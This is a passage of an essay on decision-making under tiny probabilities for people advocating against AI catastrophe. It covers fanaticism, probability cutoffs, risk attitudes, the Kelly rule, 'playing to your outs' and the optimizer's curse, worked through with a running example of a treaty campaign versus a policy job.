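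These arguments are strong against anyone who accepts totalism and wants a perfectly general rule. Tarsney (2023) agrees in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. Someone who thinks the value of lives saved has an upper limit will be less troubled by Scale Independence, but still has to answer the objection about ancient Egypt. None of the arguments helps anyone decide whether a particular tiny probability estimate is correct.

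### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

The most direct way to reject fanaticism is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the eighteenth century, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea.

Smith argues that nobody can calculate every outcome's probability precisely, so any reasonable decision rule must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and with a margin of error we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin of error too. If we may ignore outcomes below the cutoff, we may also ignore those slightly above it, then those slightly above that, until we may ignore everything. Smith's preferred cutoff also changes from one choice to the next, and when a choice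 has finitely many outcomes, it is lower than the probability of the least likely one, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism.

A common defence of expected value is that over enough independent gambles, the average result comes close to the expected one. Monton argues that we live only once, so a person who takes a few gambles at odds of 1 in a quadrillion will die long before that happens. Wilkinson thinks Monton's argument is reasonable when people are choosing for themselves, but less so when they are trying to improve the world, where many people's gambles add up. This reply works better for malaria donations than for AI treaties. Even if thousands of advocates each take a separate gamble, the world gets only one outcome on extinction, so their failures and successes cannot average out.

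The most common reason for wanting a cutoff is that fanaticism sounds crazy. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as when that chance was 1 in a million. This shows that people wrongly neglect chances of 1%, but not that they are wrong to neglect chances of 1 in a quadrillion.

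The worst problem for cutoffs is that the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas suppose a cutoff of 1 in a billion and an offer of one year of happy life. The offer is certain if one describes it as a single outcome, but if one describes it as a trillion slightly different years, each equally likely, then every outcome falls below the cutoff and one should ignore them all. As a repair, they suggest tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and leaves out the extreme ones at each end, up to the cutoff probability, except to break ties. This no longer depends on how anyone describes the outcomes, but it still has the strange implication that improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cutoff is no better than improving one life with a probability just above it.

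People who favour cutoffs also disagree about where to put them. The table shows the result of applying each proposed cutoff to the chance that each of the advocate's two plans would make a difference.

| Proposed by | Ignore chances below | Campaign (1 in 10,000) | Policy job (1 in 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | exactly on the line | ignored |
| Condorcet | about 1 in 100,000 | counts | ignored |
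| Borel | 1 in 1,000,000 | counts | exactly on the line |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | counts | counts |

Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, set the strictest cutoff. If the advocate allows for the 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the campaign's net chance falls to 1 in 12,500, and Buffon's rule excludes it. The campaign easily passes Monton's cutoff, since its chance is 200 billion times larger than his limit. The stricter cutoffs count most against the safer option, so an advocate who adopted Condorcet's would have to give up the job but could keep the campaign.

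The advocate also has to decide which probability to test. The chance of bringing about a treaty is 1 in 500, which passes all four tests. If the advocate instead treated averting a catastrophe in each of the next ten decades as a separate, equally likely outcome, each would have a chance of 1 in 100,000, and the campaign would fail Buffon's test badly. If the advocate applied a cutoff only to the probability of an outcome, as philosophers usually state the rule, no cutoff in the table would rule out either plan. The outcomes are a catastrophe, at about 10%, and no catastrophe, at about 90%. Both are far above any cutoff, and each plan only moves a little probability from one to the other.

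### Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers a way to use expected value for ordinary choices without requiring anyone to take extreme long shots. He thinks most people consider taking such long shots optional rather than irrational.

He starts from the principle, which almost nobody disputes, that choosing a stochastically dominated option is irrational. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a better chance. But this principle seems too weak to settle much. Compare saving one life for certain with a 50% chance of saving ten. The sure option gives a better chance of saving at least one life, and the gamble gives a better chance of saving at least ten, so neither dominates.

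This changes if what matters is how well the whole world goes and the chooser is very unsure about everything else in it. Given any target for the total number of lives saved, the sure life makes the difference only when everyone else's total is exactly one short. The gamble makes the difference when it succeeds and everyone else's total is one to ten short. If the chooser is so uncertain that each of those shortfalls is about equally likely, the gamble is five times as likely to make the difference. When that holds for every target, the gamble dominates, and anyone who accepts the principle must take it.

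Now suppose the gamble has only a 1 in a quadrillion chance of paying off, but the payoff is astronomical and would close any shortfall. Suppose also that when the others miss some low target, they fall exactly one life short one time in a billion. Saving one life for sure is then a million times as likely as the gamble to make the difference in reaching that target, however large the payoff. The gamble therefore doesn't dominate, and a rational person may turn it down.

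These numbers are only an illustration, but they allow a rough comparison. Suppose the advocate could instead keep an ordinary job and give $40,000 over the two years to charities that save a life for about $4,000, which would almost certainly save ten lives. In the illustration, a plan would need more than about a 1 in 100 million chance of saving everyone to dominate the donation. The campaign and the policy job both have chances well above that, so Tarsney's principle would require the advocate to prefer either of them to the donation.

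The argument applies only to people who care at least partly about the total value in the world. It also implies that what a person ought to do can depend on how uncertain they are about things they cannot affect, which is uncomfortably close to Wilkinson's complaint about ancient Egypt. Tarsney admits that this looks implausible at first but defends it. The exact line between required and optional gambles also depends on this uncertainty, which nobody can measure precisely.

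### Huge stakes and "nontrivial" probabilities

Wilkinson and Tarsney take the probabilities as given, but the philosopher David Thorstad objects to how people estimate them when the stakes are enormous.

He mainly has in mind arguments about the far future. Bostrom once estimated that a civilisation descended from ours could support 10⁵² human lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation, far more than any plan that helps only people alive today. But a future that large is likely only if humanity survives for a very long time. Many writers therefore rely on the "time of perils" claim, that the risk of extinction is high now, perhaps 10–20% this century, but will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for a million years or more.

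Thorstad thinks that nobody has given enough evidence for this. He complains that when critics say so, defenders often reply that the claim needs only a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, because the stakes are so large. He has two main objections. The first is that anybody can invent high-stakes claims, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. It would be absurd to give that a 1% chance just because it would matter so much if it were true. Most precise claims about the distant future are incompatible with each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. The second objection is that small probabilities multiply. Giving 1% to each of three independent claims that an argument needs lowers its value by a factor of a million.

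Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, says that Thorstad misread him. He was making the logical point that showing the time of perils is probably false doesn't show that the stakes are low, because even a 1% chance of enormous stakes produces a large expected value. A critic has to show that the probability is negligible. Chappell also thinks the time of perils is plausible enough to deserve some weight, and he denies that only his side has the burden of proof. Another participant in the debate added that people want to survive and will probably work to keep the risk of extinction low, whereas nobody wants a future of compulsory carols.

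Chappell is right about the logic, and Thorstad doesn't dispute it. They disagree about whether the right probability is near 1% or many orders of magnitude lower, and multiplying the probability by the payoff can't resolve that. Thorstad's demand for evidence seems fair to me, especially when a plan looks good only because of the future lives it might save.

The advocate's estimate doesn't depend on the time of perils, because it counts only people alive today, but Thorstad also doubts that the near-term risk from AI is as high as advocates say. One participant in the debate put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million. If that were the whole risk and the treaty would still halve it, the campaign's chance of averting a catastrophe would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion. It would then save 0.8 lives in expectation, fewer than the ten from the donation.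 That chance is still above Monton's cutoff, so the advocate could count it, but the campaign would lose on ordinary expected value because the danger would be too unlikely.

### Which advocacy plans the dispute affects

The dispute over very small chances does not affect the choice between the campaign and the policy job, because both aim at the same result. Counting only benefits, the campaign raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 90% to 90.01%, and the job raises it to 90.0001%. Choosing the higher chance of the same good outcome does not require fanaticism. Ignoring chances below some cutoff can make the two plans tie by ruling out both, but it cannot make the job better. An advocate who prefers the job has to argue that the campaign's numbers are wrong or that it does more harm.

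Doubts about counting very small chances also mostly don't apply to governments and large funders. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Like Lewis, they point out that people routinely take precautions against risks smaller than that.

The dispute matters more as an individual's contribution gets smaller. If the benefits scale evenly, a $10,000 gift towards that billion has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the gift saves 0.8 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 if the money went to the malaria charities. Since 1 in 100,000 is meant as a lower bound, the true chance could be higher. But if that estimate is about right, the case for the gift depends on counting future people, and the donor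 has to take a view on Thorstad's objections and perhaps on fanaticism.

At even smaller chances, the only justification for a small favour is that it might indirectly affect the survival of humanity. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get a pint out of one of Pascal's descendants without claiming magical powers. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will change it. The same argument could defend almost any request, such as buying lunch for an AI researcher or reposting a campaign video. If the only reason to agree is a chance of 1 in 10²⁰ multiplied by 10⁵² future lives, the argument depends entirely on the disputed premises.

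Yudkowsky has said that people working on existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities of huge impacts. He thinks some plans have at least a medium chance of helping, and that these should be funded ahead of long shots. The advocate's campaign has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which most people would not call medium. It could still beat the donation without counting on a vast future population, but only if the risk of catastrophe is well above 1 in 10 million and the chain of probabilities is not too optimistic.

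## When a riskier option beats a safer one

A 1 in 10,000 chance of a treaty may be large enough to matter and still seem a poor use of two years, because the advocate will almost certainly not get one. Whether that should affect the decision depends on one's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person ranks plans by expected value alone. They would have no preference between the supermarket stall and the online video in the letter-writing example, since each brings in ten letters on average. A risk-averse person would pick the stall, even if the video's average were a little higher.

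### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky argued for something close to risk neutrality in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then helped to run. He called this hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will mostly fail because a few successes should justify funding them all. He was open to projects with a more than 90% chance of failure if their expected value was high enough. He would consider a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths, and otherwise no effect, as promising as one certain to prevent 500.

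This doesn't by itself favour long shots, but Karnofsky gave separate reasons to expect the best opportunities to be risky. An idea with strong evidence and expert support probably already has funders, and private donors are freer than governments or companies to back something unproven.

His main evidence is a set of past philanthropic successes, each large enough that it could make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, according to a book by Jonathan Eig. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and the political scientist Steven Teles argues that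 these projects profoundly changed the legal profession.

These cases show that some long shots succeed, but not how often. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk of survivorship bias, but replied that he had not picked his examples from a huge field, since each of these donors would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. That is a partial answer at best, because it leaves out the grants that nobody wrote a book about. He also chose the cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. Anyone who dislikes what the conservative lawyers achieved would count their success as a large loss, much as Bostrom might count a badly designed AI treaty as one.

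Karnofsky had been more cautious four years earlier. In *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record* (2012), he warned that it is very hard to tell in advance which projects could become huge. One investment firm turned down Airbnb, despite its talented team and successful product, because the firm wasn't sure how big the company would get. He preferred a project with only a high chance of success to one with only a large possible payoff, and he wanted projects that would learn from results along the way. The advocate's campaign allows a little of this learning, since three refused meetings would be informative, but nobody could test a small treaty first.

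Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, restates the policy in *Hits-Based Giving* with more emphasis on its limits. The piece keeps the example of the two $1 million grants and says the funder has no inherent preference for high or low risk. It adds that the funder's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and that failed bets have real costs, so great uncertainty can be a practical reason to choose the safer grant.

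The funder also reports its own successes and failures, which are more useful to an AI risk advocate than the Green Revolution because several of them involved advocacy. It was the first major funder of the movement to loosen housing rules in American cities, after earlier reform efforts had repeatedly failed, and the movement has since won large reforms in California and New York. Its grants to animal welfare groups helped win promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using caged hens. It also supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but despite early momentum, most of the proposed public money never came. Of these three efforts, this one is closest to AI treaty work, because it meant persuading governments to spend money and effort on a catastrophe that might not happen.

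### Losing predictably

A foundation that makes 50 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 99.5% chance of at least one success. The campaign has a 1 in 500 chance of producing a treaty, so even if the advocate ran 20 campaigns like it over a 40-year career, the chance of ever seeing one succeed would be only about 4%. People in this position need a reason to take a bet that they will probably lose and can't repeat often enough to make a win likely.

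In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and gives three arguments for the gamble.

The first argument breaks the gamble into steps that each seem acceptable. Suppose you think that saving one life for certain is no better than a coin flip that saves two or none. By the same standard, saving two lives for certain is no better than a coin flip that saves four or none. After seven flips, you have accepted that a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128 lives is at least as good as saving one life for certain. The gamble on offer has a higher chance of success, 1 in 100, and would save far more people.

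The next argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls, in which drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. Balls 1 and 2 are equally likely to be drawn, so it makes no difference to Bob, one of the 1,000, which of them saves him, and we can move him to ball 2. We can then move Sally to ball 3, and continue until each ball saves ten people. None of these moves changes anyone's chance of being saved, but the gamble now saves ten people for certain, which is plainly better than saving one.

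Finally, suppose all 1,000 people are drowning. Each has a 0.1% chance of living if you save one of them at random and a 1% chance if you take the gamble, so every one of them would ask you to gamble.

The drowning case closely fits the choice between the campaign and the policy job. Everyone alive faces the same catastrophe, and the advocate estimates that the campaign would lower each person's risk by 1 in 10,000 and the job by 1 in 1,000,000. If people trusted those estimates, they would all prefer the campaign. The case fits the choice between the campaign and the malaria donation less well because those options help different people. A child who would otherwise die of malaria has good reason to prefer the donation.

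Carlsmith says that examples with lives, coins and urns are the easy version of the problem, because lives add up neatly and everyone agrees on the odds. One reader of his essay suspected that people choose to save the single life partly because they doubt the 1%. Someone who is 99.9% sure of saving a life must have solid grounds for it, while a claimed 1% chance could easily be far too high. That is a reason to check the estimate, but it doesn't weaken Carlsmith's arguments for cases where the estimate is right. He also warns that a likely loss is still a loss, so someone who takes a long shot should keep trying to raise its chances and shouldn't treat failure as part of the plan.

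### Wanting to make a difference

Many people defend a safer plan by saying they want to be sure of making a difference. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this desire differs from wanting the world to be better and can lead people to choose worse outcomes.

In a version of one of their examples, somebody will flip a fair coin, and the numbers stand for how good the world will be.

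| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose that, without intervention, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. Someone who dislikes risk in their own contribution may well choose A, since B has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. But A leaves the world at 20 or 10 with equal probability, while B leaves it at 21 or 10 with equal probability, so anyone who cares only about the state of the world should choose B.

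The problem gets worse when several people think this way. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equal to losing a tenth of a life, or a risky project, which saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects depend on opposite conditions, so exactly one of them will work. If both men want to be sure of their own contribution, they choose the safe projects and save a net total of 3.8 lives. If both chose the risky projects, they would be certain to save four lives between them, although one of them would save nobody.

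Greaves and colleagues suggest that the wish to make a difference oneself may come from an understandable desire for a meaningful life. They don't say the wish is wrong, but they deny that it is pure benevolence. They also point out that aversion to risk in the total outcome might well strengthen the case for work against global catastrophes, since a catastrophe is the worst possible outcome.

The policy job is safer only in the sense that it will reliably produce briefings and drafts. It has a one in a million chance of averting a catastrophe, which makes it a longer shot than the campaign. An advocate who picks the job for its reliability is judging it by the briefings it produces. Choosing the job may be reasonable for someone who could not bear two years of refusals, or who thinks briefings have value beyond AI, but its reliability isn't a reason to expect fewer deaths.

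### When a wide spread helps

Variance matters even to a risk-neutral person when success depends on reaching a threshold. Suppose a movement needs a certain amount of support to pass a law, and any less achieves nothing. A safer option is certain to add 1 unit of support. A long shot has a 10% chance of adding 5 units and otherwise adds none, so it adds 0.5 units on average, half as much as the safer option. But if the movement is 3 units short, only the long shot could add enough support to pass the law.

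- If the movement is 1 unit short, the safer option passes the law for certain and the long shot passes it 10% of the time.
- If the movement is 4 units short, the safer option cannot pass the law and the long shot still passes it 10% of the time.

The movement that is 4 units short should take the long shot, even though its average is lower, because the long shot gives it a higher chance of passing the law. This doesn't require a taste for risk, and it doesn't mean that variance is good for the movement in general. A different long shot that sometimes added 3 units would also have high variance, but it would be useless because the movement would still be short.

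The better option also depends on how much time is left. If the movement is 4 units short and can act four times before the vote, it should choose the safer option each time, which is certain to pass the law. If it can act only three times, the safer option will leave it a unit short, and its best plan is to try the long shot up to three times, which gives it about a 27% chance. Advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years tend to be more open to strange plans than those who expect it in thirty years, partly because they think steady work can't close the gap in time.

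In the United States Senate, where ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, lobbyists can sometimes see how many votes a bill still needs. A lobbyist who can reliably win over one senator should do that when the bill has 59 supporters, and should consider something bolder when it has 56 and the session ends next week. Advocates for an AI treaty have no such count. Suppose every shortfall from 1 unit to some large number is equally likely. A safer option that reliably gains 1 unit makes the difference only when the movement is exactly 1 short, while a long shot with a 10% chance of gaining 5 units makes the difference 10% of the time when the movement is 1 to 5 short. The safer option is then twice as likely to matter, which is also the ratio of the average gains, 1 unit and 0.5 units. Tarsney's argument from background uncertainty relies on the same effect.

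With these numbers, the long shot is better only if a gap of 2 to 5 units is more than nine times as likely as a gap of exactly 1, so an advocate needs some evidence about the gap before using it to justify a long shot. The relevant gap is the one that will remain after everyone else has done their work. If four volunteers each saw a 4-unit gap and concluded that safe work was hopeless, they would be mistaken, because together they could close it.

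### When a wide spread hurts

The safer option does better when the first bit of success is worth the most. Suppose a legislator takes an issue seriously after about ten letters, and the next 990 change little. The stall will nearly do the job every time, while the video will do it once in 100 attempts. If the legislator would ignore anything under 500 letters, only the video would be worth trying.

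Risk also hurts when failure uses up something that later plans will need. The Kelly rule gives gamblers an exact answer to this problem. Take a bet with a 10% chance of winning that pays 20 to 1, so a winner gets 20 for every 1 staked and keeps the stake. On average, each unit staked becomes 2.1. A gambler who cared only about the average would stake everything every time, and after ten rounds would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of having any money left. The average would be about 1,670 times the starting sum, but all of it would come from the one case where every bet won.

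Under the Kelly rule, the gambler stakes the fraction of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. That fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing divided by the payoff. Here that is 0.10 − (0.90 ÷ 20) = 0.055, or 5.5%. Someone who stakes 5.5% on each of 100 bets and wins ten of them ends up with about ten times their starting money. Someone who stakes 20% each time and has the same luck loses about 98% of their starting money, because the stakes are too large even though the odds are just as favorable.

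Advocates sometimes think of credibility as being like money, which they should risk only a little at a time. That makes some sense for someone who expects to make many more bets, but the comparison is weak in several ways.

Advocates can't stake a precise share of their credibility, such as 5.5% of it on a hunger strike, although they can often try a plan privately before attaching their name to it. A gambler can stake the money from one win on the next bet, but an advocate who wins a treaty has largely achieved what the credibility was for. If a bet is the last one that could matter, there is no point in saving credibility for afterwards, and it may be right to stake all of it.

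The loss is also hard to predict. A failed campaign might do an advocate no harm, or it might do more than they expected, including to some of their colleagues' reputations. MIRI accepts that its blunt message may lead people to discount it or stop inviting it for a while, but it expects to keep its reputation for straight talk, which it will need most later.

Finally, a gambler at a casino knows the odds, but few advocates could say that their estimates are accurate to within a factor of two. If the true chance of winning the 20 to 1 bet is 5% rather than 10%, the Kelly stake falls from 5.5% to 0.25%, and a gambler who keeps staking 5.5% will steadily lose money even though the bet is still slightly favourable.

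### Fallbacks

How bad a failure is depends on what the person can do next. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove in *Outside options and risk attitude* that access to a fallback always makes people less risk-averse. Their model covers fallbacks that people can choose after seeing how the gamble turned out, such as retraining after a bad choice of occupation or declaring bankruptcy after a bad investment.

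In the support example, the long shot alone is worth 0.5 units on average and the safer option is worth 1. But if anyone whose long shot fails can still do something worth 1 unit, the long shot is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 units, which beats the safer option. The fallback adds nothing for people who chose the safer option, since they already have 1 unit.

Curello and colleagues also prove the converse, that a fallback could explain any drop in risk aversion. An observer therefore can't tell from an advocate's long shots whether the advocate enjoys risk or has a fallback, such as savings and a standing job offer.

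The advocate can arrange the campaign so that, if it fails, it will probably fail early. Ninety per cent of the time, the statesperson never gives it a serious hearing. Suppose the advocate can find this out within three months, and the policy organisation will hold its 24-month job open until then. Trying the campaign first would be the better plan even if its real chance of averting a catastrophe were only 1 in 2,000,000, half the job's 1 in 1,000,000. The advocate would have the campaign's chance plus, nine times in ten, the chance from the remaining 21 months of the job, for a total of about 1.3 in 1,000,000.

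The model assumes that the fallback doesn't depend on how the gamble turns out, which may not hold here. A public failure could make the policy organisation withdraw its offer, and other organisations might be wary as well. In the worst case, a failed campaign would end a policy career that would otherwise have lasted another 18 years. At 1 in 1,000,000 for every two years, that career is worth 9 in 1,000,000. Losing it would lower the campaign's figure from 100 in 1,000,000 to 91, which is still far above the job's 1. But if the campaign's true figure were 10 in 1,000,000, a tenth of the original estimate, the loss would reduce it to 1 and the two plans would be level. Below that, the job would be the better choice.

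Fallbacks can also make people careless with other people's interests. Bankers who knew they wouldn't have to pay for large losses themselves made risky bets that contributed to several financial crises. An advocate with a safe job to return to has less to fear from a failed campaign, but the campaign may do just as much damage to everyone else.

### Log odds and playing to your outs

The Kelly rule maximises the average logarithm of one's money. In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed a similar goal for people working on AI risk. He wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive, and that people who agreed would struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival took it from roughly 0% to roughly 0%. He suggested that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity by the log odds of survival.

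Log odds are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. In base 2, each additional unit, or bit, doubles the odds. How much a bit raises the probability depends on the starting probability.

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

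Measured in bits, a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival counts as much as one that doubles even odds. Bits also add up, so ten of them would raise a 0.1% chance to just over 50%. People who each contribute one bit are therefore doing something worthwhile together, even if none of them can see the effect in the percentages.

Yudkowsky also meant the slogan to protect people from wishful thinking. Someone who believes that every realistic plan will fail may start to assume away the obstacles, because only the worlds without them can be saved. He thought this argument could justify one such assumption at most, but that people keep making more without counting them. After three assumptions with a 10% chance each, a person is planning for a world with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. He thought schemes made in this kind of desperation usually did harm, and he rejected lying and other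 unethical shortcuts for the same reason.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, answered him in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a card that could still win the game for a player who is losing. Good players who are far behind stop trying to limit their losses, because that would only delay defeat. They work out which card could save them and play as though they might draw it. The movement that is 4 units short is in the same position.

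Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's goal and thought their strategies were identical, but he objected to the mood of "dying with dignity," which made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He added that his advice did not mean betting on one unlikely scheme. Someone with no outs should look for some, and someone who sees that several things must all go right can reasonably work on one of them, even if the others look doubtful.

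Several readers thought the card game was a poor model. A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. Advocates who assume they know all the outs may ruin others they never noticed. One reader's example of an out was that things are less bad than they look, in which case ordinary sensible work beats almost any desperate gamble. Another pointed out that inventing a plan that does huge damage is much easier than inventing one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans and a few dangerous ones could do net harm. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash schemes tend to be bad at carrying them out. He was more worried about people who had stopped looking for plans at all, and mentioned a leading researcher who had lost motivation after hearing that every plan would fail.

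The readers have the stronger argument about plans, but Ladish may still be right about motivation, which probably varies from person to person. The most important part of his advice is that an out has to be real before anyone plays to it, and that part is the most likely to be lost when the advice is shortened to a slogan.

A separate problem with using log odds as a goal is that averaging them can rank the same gamble in two ways. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But averaging the log odds of the two halves gives a result equivalent to only about 0.32%, which is worse. The ranking depends on whether you average before or after finding out which half is real. Someone who took this goal literally might even refuse free information about humanity's chances, since finding out the answer would lower their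 average log odds.

Yudkowsky defended log odds as a short-term guide. He argued that people facing very poor odds should expect to need many small improvements that multiply together, as a gambler's winnings do, and that trying to gain bits of log odds keeps them working on those improvements. He agreed that the long-term goal is the probability of survival itself.

Raising average log odds and raising the probability of survival still favor different work when people are unsure how bad things are. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. One project would add two bits if the chance is 0.1%, another would add half a bit if the chance is 50%, and each would do nothing otherwise. By average log odds, the first project is four times as good. By probability, the second is almost 30 times as good, because it adds 4.3 percentage points on average and the first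 adds 0.15. People who care about survival should choose the second. Planning for the hopeful case makes sense here because it is as likely as the other. It would become the wishful thinking Yudkowsky warned against if the hopeful case had a 1 in 1,000 chance and people kept planning for it out of habit.

In the running example, the choice of goal makes little difference. The campaign is 100 times as good as the job when measured by probability and about 134 times as good when measured by average log odds.

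### Spreading bets across a movement

Another of Ladish's readers imagined 100 people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do many unrelated things that often worked against each other. A movement that wants the benefits of long shots has to consider how its members' bets affect one another.

If one treaty is enough, a second success adds little, which is a reason to try different approaches. Suppose that projects within each approach have many small successes and a few large ones, and that only the best result in each approach counts. If results follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for this pattern, the first project in an approach is expected to add that approach's average result, the second adds half that average, the third adds a third of it, and so on. A movement that can run seven projects across three approaches with average results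 of 4, 2 and 1 does best with four projects in the first, two in the second and one in the third. A funder who looked only at the averages would put all seven into the first.

The number of independent attempts matters a lot. If 500 people each ran a different campaign with a 1 in 500 chance of bringing about a treaty, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But the campaigns would share the same political climate. Suppose that in half of possible futures governments are so hostile to a treaty that nothing works, and that in the other half each campaign has a 1 in 250 chance. Each campaign still has a 1 in 500 chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 43%, and adding more campaigns could never raise it above 50%. A movement can guard against this only by including some plans that would work in a hostile climate, such as developing better safety techniques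 that companies could adopt without a treaty.

Spreading bets in this way requires individuals to accept more risk than they might like. If everyone insists on being sure of their own contribution, as Rio and Renzo did, the movement ends up with 500 people in policy jobs and nobody approaching the statesperson. A funder can make riskier work easier to accept by promising to support people if their campaigns fail, which gives them the kind of fallback Curello and colleagues describe.

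Long shots also depend on safer work. A statesperson who agrees to sponsor a treaty will need a draft text and experts who can answer other governments' questions about how to monitor AI chips. The advocate's 20% chance that sponsorship leads to a treaty depends on people in ordinary policy jobs having already prepared these things. If enough of them left to pursue statespeople themselves, that 20% would fall, and every long shot in the movement would be worth less.

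## Why long shots look better on paper than they are

The advocate's estimate for the campaign, 1 in 10,000, is the product of four guesses. The advocate is considering the campaign only because that estimate came out high, so they should expect the real odds to be worse, even if each guess was as likely to be too low as too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an advocate compares ten plans that, unknown to them, are equally good. Each estimate is right on average but contains an independent random error. The plan with the highest estimate is the one with the most favorable error, and anyone who picks it should expect it to do worse than estimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006.

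The more plans you compare, the more the best-looking one tends to disappoint. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces earlier results for equally good plans when the errors in estimating them follow a bell curve. With three plans, the best-looking one appears better than it is by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. The average is 1.03 with four plans and 1.54 with ten.

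Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the curse also affects options that differ in quality. The chosen plan is the one with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's. Its true value is no higher than the best plan's, so its estimate overshoots by at least as much. The best plan's estimate is right on average, so the chosen plan's estimate is right or too high on average.

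Real differences in quality weaken the curse, because the plan that ranks first is then usually the best one. This table gives the results for three options equally spaced in quality, in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

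*The Optimizer's Curse* originally gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) explained in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that a mistake in the simulation had made the curse look milder than it is.

Errors do less damage when all the options share them. Suppose two equally good plans each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the advocate will then pick a plan whose estimate is too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50%, and the chosen estimate is right on average. Treaty campaigns, for example, all rely on a guess about how much a treaty would lower the risk. If that guess is wrong, their estimates are all off by the same factor, and their ranking stays the same. But their advantage over a malaria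 donation, which doesn't rely on the guess, could shrink or disappear.

The curse is worst for long shots because their estimates contain the largest errors. Suppose five of the ten equally good plans are ordinary ones, with estimates typically off by a factor of about 1.3, and five are long shots, with estimates typically off by a factor of 10. A long shot will rank first about 95% of the time. On average, the best-looking long shot will look about 14 times as good as it is, compared with about 1.3 times for the best-looking ordinary plan.

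People who choose without doing any arithmetic can also overrate the option they pick. Coverage Critic (2019) points out that an informal comparison of funding opportunities still involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which means moving an uncertain estimate toward what is typical of similar plans. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves. Smith and Winkler recommended a version of this.

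Karnofsky, a co-founder of the evidence-based charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for shrinkage to donors in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He asks readers to choose between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more.

The website BeerAdvocate handled this problem by scoring every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time. Three 5-star reviews would give a beer a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would give it about 4.70. A beer therefore needs a lot of good reviews to score far above the average.

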